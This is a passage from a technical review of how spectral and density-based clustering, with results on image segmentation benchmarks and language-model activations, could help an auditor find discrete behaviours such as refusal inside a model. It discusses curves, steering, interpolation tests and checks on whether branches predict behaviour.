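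The table gives DiffCut's scores on six benchmarks. It also compares DiffCut with a version that chooses the number of segments from the largest relative eigengap and finds them all at once. The last two columns show scores without the final refinement.

| Benchmark | DiffCut | DiffCut, unrefined | Eigengap version, unrefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object) | 65.2 | 62.0 | 61.5 |
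| Pascal Context (59 categories) | 56.5 | 54.1 | 53.3 |
| COCO-Object (80 kinds of object) | 34.1 | 32.0 | 29.8 |
| COCO-Stuff-27 (27 broad categories) | 49.1 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Cityscapes (27 categories in street scenes) | 30.6 | 28.4 | 25.3 |
| ADE20K (150 categories) | 44.3 | 42.4 | 38.9 |

Recursion did better on five of the six benchmarks, and its average score over all six was 1.6 points higher. When Couairon and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, the refined scores fell by an average of 5.5 points. DiffCut's success therefore seems to depend more on good activations than on how it chooses the number of groups.

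### One set of photographs, two right answers

DiffCut used the same ceiling of 0.5 on every benchmark. Raising the similarities to the power 10 makes the scores less sensitive to that ceiling but doesn't determine how fine the division should be.

COCO-Object and COCO-Stuff-27 use the same photographs, but people labelled them in different detail. Couairon and colleagues tried three ceilings on 200 labelled images for each dataset. The best ceiling was 0.75 for COCO-Object, which has finer labels, and 0.35 for COCO-Stuff-27. Tuning raised the unrefined score from 32.0 to 38.7 on COCO-Object and from 46.1 to 48.6 on COCO-Stuff-27.

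The activations were the same in both cases, so they can't determine which ceiling is right. Someone had to decide what counted as an object, and the auditor would have to make a similar decision about behaviours.

Ivanova, Aversa and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Segmentation by Diffusing, Walking and Cutting*, try to remove the choice. They also use recursive Ncut, but build the graph from the attention weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which record how strongly each patch draws on the others. With a fixed ceiling, their score on COCO-Stuff-27 was 44.0 at 0.4 and 43.1 at 0.5, but only 32.1 at 0.6. Their automatic rule compares the Ncut of each split with

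nT / 2m

where n is the number of nodes, m the number of links and T their total weight. It scored 46.6, better than any of the three fixed ceilings.

The rule depends on the scale of the weights, which has nothing to do with the groups. Multiplying every weight by 10 makes the rule's threshold ten times higher but leaves the Ncut unchanged. The score also depends on which attention layers go into the graph, and using only the most detailed ones lowered it to 36.4. Ivanova and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that someone has to choose.

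### What later methods have achieved

Later methods score higher than DiffCut, although differences in set-up make some of the comparisons unreliable. In *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies*, Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan (2026) keep recursive Ncut but improve the activations by combining attention with deeper activations and choosing, for each patch, how much noise the network should be removing. Their method beat DiffCut on five of six benchmarks when both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and images of 512 by 512 pixels. On COCO-Stuff-27, it scored 45.0 and DiffCut scored 19.7.

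However, DiffCut's original scores, which came from a newer network and larger images, are higher than those of Nakhli and colleagues on five of the six. Ivanova and colleagues had found a similar reversal on COCO-Stuff-27. Without refinement, their method scored 46.6 to DiffCut's 31.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 41.3 to DiffCut's 46.1 on the newer network. DiffCut's scores on this benchmark range from 19.7 to 49.5.

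Nakhli and colleagues also ran recursive Ncut on activations from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. This combination scored 40.2 on COCO-Stuff-27 but only 9.0 on Cityscapes, where their own activations gave 27.8. This again suggests that the choice of activations affects the score more than the cutting method does.

Their work also bears on nested groups. At low noise, a patch on a truck's tyre resembles other parts of the wheels, while at high noise it resembles the whole truck. To find where one level of detail changes to the next, they build a graph whose nodes are noise levels and look for sudden changes in its Fiedler vector. Most patches had three to five levels of detail, and the second gave the best segments. The count doesn't show whether the levels are distinct or are arbitrary cuts through a gradual change, because a program that searches for steps can also divide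 a smooth curve into several.

Mahatha, Dolz and Desrosiers (2026), in *SPARK*, segment images without using eigenvectors. They argue that eigenvectors of these graphs are unstable and that normalized cuts favour large pieces of similar size, which most photographs don't suit. Their method follows a random walk between patches. It repeatedly computes the probabilities of where the walk will be after two steps, raises them to a power so that likely moves become more likely, and removes the smallest. Eventually the walk can no longer leave certain groups of patches, and these groups become the segments. They compare the method with DiffCut using the same network, image size and refinement for both.

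| Benchmark | DiffCut | Random walk | Random walk with links between neighbouring patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 65.2 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Pascal Context | 56.5 | 56.9 | 57.7 |
| COCO-Object | 34.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| COCO-Stuff-27 | 49.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Cityscapes | 30.6 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| ADE20K | 44.3 | 44.1 | 48.0 |

The full method wins on all six benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points. Without the extra links between neighbouring patches, the average gain is only 0.9 points, and DiffCut is slightly ahead on two benchmarks. Most of the improvement comes from these links, so the results are weak evidence against using eigenvectors. The method also has its own setting for the level of detail, a power that merges objects when it is too low and breaks them up when it is too high.

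Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026), in *Excite, Attend and Segment (EASe)*, build segments from the bottom up. They sharpen DINOv3 activations to the level of single pixels, form many small groups and merge the most similar. This gave the best results on eight of nine benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.7 points on the seven standard ones. The merging produces a series of divisions from fine to coarse, and they use up to 200 human-labelled images from each dataset to choose the level of detail.

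*Diffuse2Seg* (Hümmer, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) produces overlapping outlines that range from parts to whole objects, instead of choosing a single level. The method starts from a grid of points and spreads outward from each through the attention weights. On five kinds of image, it beat earlier methods by 4.3 to 7.1 points in average recall, which is roughly the share of labelled objects that at least one of up to 1,000 outlines matches well. Average recall doesn't penalize extra outlines, so these scores aren't comparable with DiffCut's.

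### Why photographs are a favourable case

Objects in a photograph usually have sharp edges, so little in the picture is halfway between a car and the road, but a response can easily be halfway between refusal and compliance, for example by answering part of a question and declining the rest. Image patches also have positions, and neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. The auditor's responses have no positions, so the links that helped Mahatha and colleagues most have no obvious counterpart.

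Researchers used labels to design the methods as well as to test them. Couairon and colleagues, for example, compared layers and amounts of noise by their scores on Pascal VOC. An auditor looking for unknown behaviours can't tune a layer or a ceiling this way. The auditor could tune them on labels for known behaviours, such as refusal, but settings that work for refusals may not work for a rare behaviour.

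Ivanova and colleagues point out that a benchmark score measures agreement with one set of human labels. In one photograph, their method separated a bear from a bird, but both were labeled "animal", so the extra segment counted as a mistake. When they used the labels to merge segments of the same category, their average score per image rose from 38.0 to 64.5, so much of the apparent error came from dividing images more finely than the labels did.

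These scores can't show whether a split is real, because they treat all extra segments alike. Suppose the labels mark only a baseball player and a clear sky. Separating the player's glove and cutting the sky in half would both count as errors, even though the glove is a real part of the scene and half the sky is an arbitrary piece of a continuous region.

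## What clustering of language-model activations has found

No published study seems to have run full recursive spectral bisection on a large set of language-model activations. Berg and colleagues made a single cut among four names, and Couairon and colleagues ran the whole recursion on an image generator. The evidence for language models is therefore indirect, coming partly from other clustering methods and partly from researchers who looked for smooth curves instead of groups.

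### A tree of two-way splits

A 2026 experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes closest to recursive spectral bisection. It used recursive two-means clustering, which splits the activations into two clusters with k-means, then splits each cluster the same way. As in spectral bisection, each split uses only the activations in its own branch, but the method uses no graph or Fiedler vector.

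The author ran 50,000 documents through the model, keeping the first 512 tokens of each, and recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token except the first. This gave nearly 25 million activations, which the author centred and scaled to length 1. The author then built the tree from a random sample of one million. Ordinary k-means produced the first 64 clusters, and five rounds of splitting each cluster in two produced 2,048. The tree has no stopping rule, so the number of leaves is not evidence about the model.

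Many of the clusters are easy to name. The first 64 include clusters of adjectives, nouns, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster splits into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical things then split into objects and spaces. Three leaves contain the word "in", one for its use after verbs, one for its use in medical texts and one for its use at the start of sentences. Other splits don't separate anything meaningful. For example, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appear on both sides of the split in the verb cluster.

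To measure how coherent the clusters were, the author showed another language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one set from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. That model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 79% for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are the learned parts it uses to rebuild activations.

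The author points out that this comparison may favour the clusters. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, and the judge saw only the 20 most typical. A feature had about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets were about half of them and included weak examples.

The test also can't detect whether there are gaps between clusters. Suppose 10,000 responses lie evenly along a scale of formality and someone cuts the scale into 64 pieces. The 20 responses nearest the centre of one piece cover about 0.2% of the scale, while 20 responses from different pieces typically cover about 90%. A judge would easily tell the two sets apart, even though the cuts are arbitrary. Showing the judge snippets from just either side of a border would be more informative. The scores also don't help in deciding where to stop splitting, since they were already near-perfect at 64 clusters and rose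 only slightly with further splits.

### Peaks in the density of activations

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for gaps directly. They gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects, and recorded the activation of the last token of each prompt. Their method has three steps:

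1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d, the number of directions in which neighbouring activations really vary.
2. Estimate the density around each activation as ρ = k/(NV). Here N is the number of activations, k is 16, and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches the 16th nearest neighbour.
3. Find the peaks in density and the saddle between each pair of neighbouring peaks, which is the densest crossing point from one to the other. Merge two peaks unless log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) is significantly above zero.

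A peak that survives the third step is close to a mode, and an evenly filled line should give few such peaks. The threshold for significance is 1.6 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about 5% of the time. It isn't adjusted for the number of peaks compared, so a few of the surviving peaks could be accidental.

In the first half of Llama-3-8B, the method found between 60 and 70 modes when the prompt included solved examples, and fewer than 40 when it didn't. In the second half it found between 10 and 20. With five examples, the modes at the best layer matched the questions' subjects with an adjusted Rand index of 0.82, and in 75 of 77 modes, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27.

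This is the best evidence that some language-model activations have real gaps between them. The cause of the gaps is less clear. The solved examples came from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject probably shared most of their text. The groups may partly reflect the network's inputs, as with Berg and colleagues' agents that received identical inputs.

Many activations also lay between the peaks. Doimo and colleagues counted the "core" points, which lie in regions dense enough to assign them reliably to a peak. Early in the network, about 60% of activations were core points when the prompt contained examples, and about 20% when it didn't. A bisection tree built on the activations without examples would also assign the remaining 80% or so to clusters, without marking them as doubtful.

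The intrinsic dimension of the activations is another obstacle for spectral methods. Without examples in the prompt, it peaked at about 14 in the middle of Llama-3-8B. A similarity graph of 9,181 points in 14 dimensions needs links longer than about 0.6 times the size of the region, according to the formula for how far links must reach and ignoring constant factors. Links that long would blur most local gaps.

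The auditor could instead start from the peaks and build the tree upwards. Doimo and colleagues do this by defining the dissimilarity of two modes as

S = log ρ(highest peak) − log ρ(saddle)

and joining the modes with the shallowest dip between them first. With examples in the prompt, related subjects ended up close together in the tree. Every leaf of such a tree has passed a test for a gap, which isn't true of a leaf made by repeated halving.

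### Clusters of susceptibilities

*Towards Spectroscopy* reports 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small language model (14 million parameters). Its method resembles spectral bisection but clusters susceptibilities instead of activations. A susceptibility estimates how one component of the network would respond if a particular token, in its context, counted slightly more in the training data.

The researchers estimate it by sampling many versions of the network with slightly different weights w, then computing

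χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

where φ is a measurement on one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), ℓ is the prediction error on the chosen token, and L is the average error. Each token gets one such number per head. Two tokens have similar lists if the network predicts them in similar ways, but their activations needn't be close together.

From 780,000 of these lists, the researchers built a nearest-neighbour graph. They picked a random node and ranked the others by how often a random walk that keeps returning to that node would visit them. They then cut the ranking at the point with the lowest conductance:

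conductance = (weight of links leaving the group) / (total degree of the group)

The conductance of the smaller side of a split is the Cheeger cut. The method removes each group it finds and starts again from another node, rejecting groups whose conductance is too high. Unlike bisection, it can leave points unclustered, and it can find a small group without first splitting a large one. This would suit an auditor looking for 40 strange responses among 10,000.

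The clusters often group tokens by function rather than spelling. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one. In most of the 30 random clusters that the researchers checked by hand, a single theme described more than 90% of the members.

They also compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, and found a match for 259 of the 510. They warn against reading too much into that rate, because several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to only one cluster.

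In graphs rebuilt from the susceptibilities of larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the Pythia-14M clusters still had conductance well below 1, while random sets of tokens had conductance near 1. This shows that the same tokens stay close together, but it is weak evidence of gaps between clusters, because any compact piece of a continuum also has lower conductance than a random set. For example, if 1,000 nodes are linked in a row, 100 consecutive nodes from the middle have a total degree of 200 and two links leaving, so their conductance is 0.01.

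When the researchers searched for clusters afresh in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that distances become noisier in higher dimensions, that sampling becomes harder, and that larger models respond to more patterns at once. The number of clusters therefore doesn't measure how many things a model can do.

### Rings and other curves

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that activations for the days of the week and the months of the year form rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that activations for the years of the twentieth century form a ring in GPT-2.

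The rings were found by clustering the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, rather than the activations. Similar directions went into the same cluster, and activations rebuilt from one cluster of directions formed a whole ring. Clustering the activations could have cut the same ring into pieces.

The ring of weekday activations is partly discrete. Engels and colleagues describe the days as seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But when they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", the activations moved towards Monday and Wednesday respectively. The gaps in the first data set arose at least partly because its texts named days without times.

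Bisection would find the correct leaves for such a ring, but the branches above them would misrepresent how the days are related. If the seven days are equal groups in a ring, each linked only to its neighbours, the lowest Ncut separates three adjacent days from the other four. Seven different splits share this lowest value. One tree might therefore put Monday with Tuesday and Wednesday, and another might put it with Saturday and Sunday, though both could end in the same seven leaves.

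Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves in Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days, age, temperature and colour. They wrote a template for each concept, varied only the concept's value, and plotted the activations. When they moved activations from one value towards the next, such as from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

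That seems to conflict with the result of Gupta and colleagues, who moved activations around the weekday ring of the same model and saw the output change in seven steps. The two results may be compatible, because a curve that is flat near each day and steep in between is still smooth. The experiments also measured different outputs and may have intervened at different layers.

Bhalla and colleagues caution that researchers call these curved shapes "manifolds" partly by convention and partly in the hope that the term is accurate. Their templates also make smooth variation easy to see because they hold everything else fixed, just as using questions from 57 separate subjects makes groups easy to see.

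A method that searches for separate features can represent a single curve as several of them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. Ten learned features respond to this count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once, and they get wider as the count rises.

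The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form one twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average for one count with the average for another, the model broke its lines in different places, so the curve affects what the model does. The ten features are better described as covering overlapping stretches of that curve.

Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often break curves into fragments. This weakens one argument for the susceptibility clusters, which is that some of them match autoencoder features. A match shows that the two methods picked out similar tokens, but not that the tokens form a separate group, because both methods can pick out a piece of the same curve.

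### When the shape changes between layers

A network can represent a concept on a ring at one layer and compute with it in another form elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model represents months on a ring but adds them as ordinary base-10 numbers, using the same 28 neurons it uses for weekdays and hours. Late layers then convert the sum back to a position on the ring.

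In the middle layers, several circular patterns represent the sum at once. One separates odd sums from even ones, and another sorts sums by their remainder after division by 5. These are crossed attributes, like language and refusal, so no single tree represents both faithfully. Clustering the same prompts at an early and a middle layer could produce two quite different trees, each correct for its layer.

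Real activations only approximate these ideal patterns. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations closer to ideal circles, without training it on the answers. Accuracy on the month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%.

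Much of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the circles. Todd and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions that had changed most. A clear shape in a plot, such as a ring or a set of clusters, may leave out much of what the network uses.

### Regions of a chosen size

Some methods describe activations with both groups and gradual variation. *From Directions to Regions* models an activation x as

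x = μ(k) + W(k)z + ε

where μ(k) is the centre of region k, W(k)z is a shift along ten directions specific to that region, and ε is noise. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers films, and its directions separate genres. Another covers only the word "National", and its directions reflect how the word is used.

The researchers chose the number of regions themselves and tried 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000. With more regions, a larger share of them were narrow, especially in Gemma-2-2B. Broad concepts such as emotions usually spread over several neighbouring regions. The regions can overlap, and many small ones can lie along a single curve, so a good fit with 32,000 regions doesn't imply 32,000 modes.

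*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a distance threshold instead of the number of regions. The method uses some observed activations as examples and assigns each of the others to the nearest example within the threshold. The threshold therefore controls the number of regions. If the data evenly fill a flat two-dimensional area, halving the threshold gives roughly four times as many regions.

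The eigenvectors can also map activations without splitting them into groups. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* builds a random walk over activations from Llama 3.1 70B and uses its slowest-decaying patterns as smooth coordinates for a map. These patterns are closely related to the Fiedler vector, and applying a threshold to them would produce groups instead.

### Disagreement over the number of clusters

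If activations or texts fell into clearly separate groups, different methods should find similar numbers of groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this by checking an earlier claim that when many language models write a metaphor about time, the responses form just two clusters.

They collected 750 responses from 15 models on each of 12 topics. Their data were embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from the finished text, so the results describe the responses and not the activations of the models that wrote them. They applied three methods:

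- A mixture model, which fits rounded clusters on a sphere and adds more as long as the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for complexity.
- HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can label sparse points as noise.
- The eigengap heuristic, applied to a similarity graph.

They also repeated the analysis on 2,150 responses about time from the earlier study.

| Data | Mixture model | HDBSCAN | Eigengap |
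|---|---|---|---|
| 12 topics, 750 responses each | 22–41 clusters | 6–17 | 4–23 |
| Earlier responses about time | 42 | 5 | 4 |

The results of all three methods contradict the claim of two clusters, which the test was meant to check. On the earlier responses, however, the mixture model finds about ten times as many clusters as the eigengap method. One likely reason is that the mixture model uses several rounded clusters to cover a single long or curved group. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the exact counts depend on each method's settings.

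They also had a language model label what each of their own 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, and 23 rare comparisons together in 6.0%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses offered several metaphors. None of the cluster counts shows that one idea dominated while many others were uncommon. Schaeffer and colleagues note that groups based on content need not match dense regions in the embeddings.

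### Groups at one scale and gradual change at another

Language-model activations could plausibly form separate groups for tasks or topics, with gradual variation inside each group. *Towards Spectroscopy* lists line breaks in text of limited width as one of its clusters, which suggests that this task is distinct from others. Within the same task, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count on a continuous curve. The two findings come from different models and different measurements.

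Gradual variation can also connect discrete outcomes. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how gpt-oss-20b chose between four moves in a small maze drawn in text. The average probability of the move it eventually chose rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The probability may have changed suddenly within single decisions, where the preferred move switched about six times before settling. Even so, activations from across the reasoning might fill the space between the four outcomes.

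A split's depth in the tree doesn't show whether it reflects a hierarchy or a continuum. By Nava and Wyart's theorem, broad distinctions come before finer ones for words in a regular hierarchy, but a continuous line also divides into broad pieces first. The change in Ncut from one level to the next may be more useful for telling the two apart.

Take eight groups of 100 responses, arranged in a line. Within each group, neighbours have links of weight 1, while a single link of weight 0.01 joins each group to the next. Compare this with an unbroken line of 800 responses in which every link has weight 1:

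| Round of splitting | Ncut, eight groups | Ncut, unbroken line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the unbroken line, the Ncut roughly doubles every round. With eight groups, it doubles twice, then rises 200-fold when the method begins to cut through the groups. A sudden rise along a branch could therefore mark the level where separate groups end and gradual variation begins. With a fixed ceiling of 0.5, the method would not detect this rise and would keep cutting in both cases.

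Real data would probably show a smaller jump, since links between groups are rarely 100 times weaker than links within them. If the groups differed in size, the jump would also come at different depths in different branches. The auditor would have to check each branch separately and compare its jump with any rise in simulated data without groups.

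## Whether a branch corresponds to a behaviour

Even when a branch passes every test for a gap, the model may behave the same way on both sides of it. Topic, language, format and length all affect activations, whether or not they affect what the model does.

The density peaks in Llama-3-8B that closely matched the questions' subjects are an example. Doimo and colleagues also compared the peaks with the answers, the letters A to D. With five solved examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index for the letters stayed below 0.05 in the later layers, and about 70% of the activations in the last layers belonged to a single peak. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the index to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B and about 0.45 in the larger Llama-3-70B.

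A model can answer accurately even if the activations for different answers don't form separate peaks. As Doimo and colleagues point out, an activation only has to fall on the correct side of a decision boundary, and many activations can lie close to it. A tree built on gaps could therefore separate subjects the auditor doesn't care about and fail to separate the answers.

### Predicting behaviour from the branch

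The auditor can start by checking whether branch membership predicts behaviour on new responses to similar questions. Suppose the model refuses 36% of questions about drugs and 6% of other questions, wherever they fall in the tree. A branch of 1,000 responses, 800 of them to drug questions, then has a refusal rate of 30%. If only 100 of the 9,000 responses outside the branch are to drug questions, the refusal rate there is 6.3%. This gap comes entirely from the branch's larger share of drug questions, so it disappears when the auditor compares drug questions only with other drug questions.

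The check has four steps:

1. Assign each new response to the branch that contains most of its nearest neighbours.
2. Label the behaviour in each new response without looking at its branch.
3. Sort the new responses by topic, language, format and length, and compare branches only within these groups.
4. Shuffle the branch labels within each group 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled labels predict behaviour at least as well as the real ones.

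Testing a branch against behaviour labels isn't circular, as testing it on the activations that produced the split would be, because the split didn't use the labels. However, the auditor's vectors are averages over the words of each response, so a branch might predict refusal only because its responses contain phrases such as "I can't help with that", which a text search would also find. A harder test uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

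Matching can also remove a real effect. Refusing often makes a response shorter, so matching on response length discards part of the difference in behaviour. It is safer to match on prompt features first, then report the result both with and without matching on response length.

### Comparing the branch with a linear score

A branch may predict behaviour only because it roughly indicates a response's position along a continuum. To check this, the auditor can draw a line through the average activations of the two branches and score each new response by its position along that line. If behaviour changes gradually along the line, the score should predict it better than branch membership does.

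Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the border at 0.5. The table shows how much of the variation in refusals each predictor explains.

| Chance of refusal | Branch membership | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0% to 100% | 25% | 33% |
| Jumps from 10% to 90% at the border | 64% | 48% |

In the gradual case, adding branch membership to the score does not improve the prediction. In the other case, it raises the explained variation from 48% to 64%. Branch membership would also add some predictive power if the chance of refusal followed a smooth S-shaped curve, so the auditor should compare membership with a flexible smooth curve as well as a straight line.

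### Building the tree on a random network

Text has enough structure to produce interpretable groups even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each learned feature, then used that explanation to judge which tokens activated the feature.

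In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell nearly to chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random input vector, so much of the apparent structure probably came from words having the same input vector every time. A measure of how many distinct tokens activate a feature distinguished trained from random networks better. It increased with depth in trained models, while features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

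The auditor can run the same 10,000 prompts and responses through a randomized copy of the model, build a second tree and compare the branches. A branch that appears in both trees isn't evidence of anything the model learned. It may still match a difference in behaviour, since refusals share wording that even a random network could pick up. The write-up of the two-means tree on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists this control as future work.

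### Inserting a cluster centre

That author did test whether the clusters affect the model's output, by replacing the activation after layer 20 at the last token of a prompt. The replacement was in the direction of a cluster's centre and as far from the average of all activations as the original.

The author shows two examples. In the first, the prompt ended with "import java", the start of a line of code, and the unaltered model continued with other names from the "java" family. After the author inserted the centre of a cluster for the token "org", the model continued with names from the "org" family instead. The second prompt stopped mid-sentence, after "was". When the author inserted the centre of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops, the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

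Two examples from a tree with 2,048 leaves are little evidence, and the author gives no overall success rate. If the method worked for only 22% of clusters, it would work for both of two randomly chosen clusters about 5% of the time. Both clusters also consist mostly of a single token in a particular context. Inserting the activation of one ordinary "org" token would probably have had much the same effect, so the examples don't show that the cluster itself matters.

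A larger trial could show that moving an activation into a cluster reliably changes the output, but it wouldn't show that the cluster is discrete. Even if formality varies continuously and the auditor splits it in the middle, inserting the average of the formal half should make the reply more formal.

Researchers often change behaviour by *steering*, which adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as steering gets stronger, the expression of a trait typically rises, peaks and then declines, while coherence falls throughout. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) finds that autonomy and deference increase smoothly until the output collapses. Eagerness to use tools changed less smoothly. Moderate steering made performance worse, while strong steering produced a new, stable behaviour.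 The researchers saw this pattern, which suggests a switch, only because they tried several strengths.

### Moving between branches in small steps

To test for discreteness, the auditor can move an activation gradually from one branch to the other and see whether behaviour jumps. With activations A and B from the two branches, the points along the way are

A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

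Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran this test with 50 values of α in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the activation at the last token after the first layer and measured how far the final layer's activation moved, as a share of its total movement. A steady change gives a straight line with slope 1. If the whole change happens within a tenth of the path, the average slope there is 10. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) uses a similar measure, the largest rate of change in the output over 40 steps between two sentences.

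For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed near either prompt and jumped in between. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on several models. The output changed at an almost steady rate in untrained models, and the jumps became sharper with training and model size. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

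A steep rise in probability doesn't prove there is a jump, because the last step of a language model converts scores to probabilities along an S-shaped curve. Suppose the score for refusing minus the score for complying rises steadily from −6 to 6. The probability of refusal is then 5% a quarter of the way along and 95% at three quarters. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that steering gives an S-shaped curve even in a simplified model where the scores depend linearly on the activation. The auditor should therefore plot the score difference, which is a straight line in this example. Janiak and colleagues found jumps in both the score difference and the final activations, so the conversion to probabilities doesn't explain their result.

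The same gradual quantity can also look more like a switch at one layer than at another. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steers models between short and long time horizons, and the response gets steeper at later layers in all 14 combinations of model and condition.

The output may also jump between two branches for reasons unrelated to the border between them. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how fast the output changed. They typically found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly, between activations from random pieces of real text. There was usually no barrier between synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5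 is chance and 1 is perfect.

If barriers separate most pairs of real activations, a barrier between two branches is weak evidence for the split. To be stronger evidence, it must be higher than the barriers between equally distant pairs within one branch, and it must lie near where the tree cuts.

Finlayson and colleagues also studied refusal, which is close to the auditor's case. Along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins, which are regions where the later layers draw activations together. Refusals fell into one and compliant responses into the other. Moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. This is good evidence that refusal can be a behavioural mode, though the researchers call it an illustrative case study and found the direction using labelled requests. The study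 also doesn't show that few activations lie between the basins.

Points on a straight line between two activations may be unlike any activation that real text produces. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) asked image-generating models for intermediate states, such as weather between sunny and stormy. The activations rarely lay on the straight line between the two extremes. A sudden change along that line might therefore occur because the line leaves the region of normal activations. The auditor can check this with real intermediate cases, such as responses that answer half of a question and decline the rest.

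An average over a whole response also has no single place in the network where the auditor could insert it. The test is easier to run if the auditor builds the tree from activations at one position, such as the end of the prompt.

### Grouping examples by computation

Another approach clusters examples by how the network reached its output. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of a network's connections that can reproduce its behaviour on a task. For each example, they estimated how much every connection contributed to the answer. They then reduced these estimates to 20 numbers per example and grouped the examples with k-means.

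To find out where the mechanisms really differed, they made 32 variants of four simple tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in the remaining 7, which are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

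Clustering recovered those seven differences well. When the task was to work out who receives an object, every example fell into a cluster dominated by one variant. When the task was to recall which object is in which box, 87% to 99% did, compared with 50% for random assignment. Circuits built from the clusters gave weaker results, dividing the variants clearly in four of the seven cases, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters themselves, because their automatic rule split these datasets too finely.

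The box task suggests that mechanisms themselves can vary gradually. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list of boxes overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, where 1 means identical circuits. The overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Clustering put examples from the eighth position in their own cluster but spread those from the third and fourth over several. An auditor who compared only the first and last positions would see two mechanisms and miss the gradual change between them.

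### Grouping answers by meaning and mechanism

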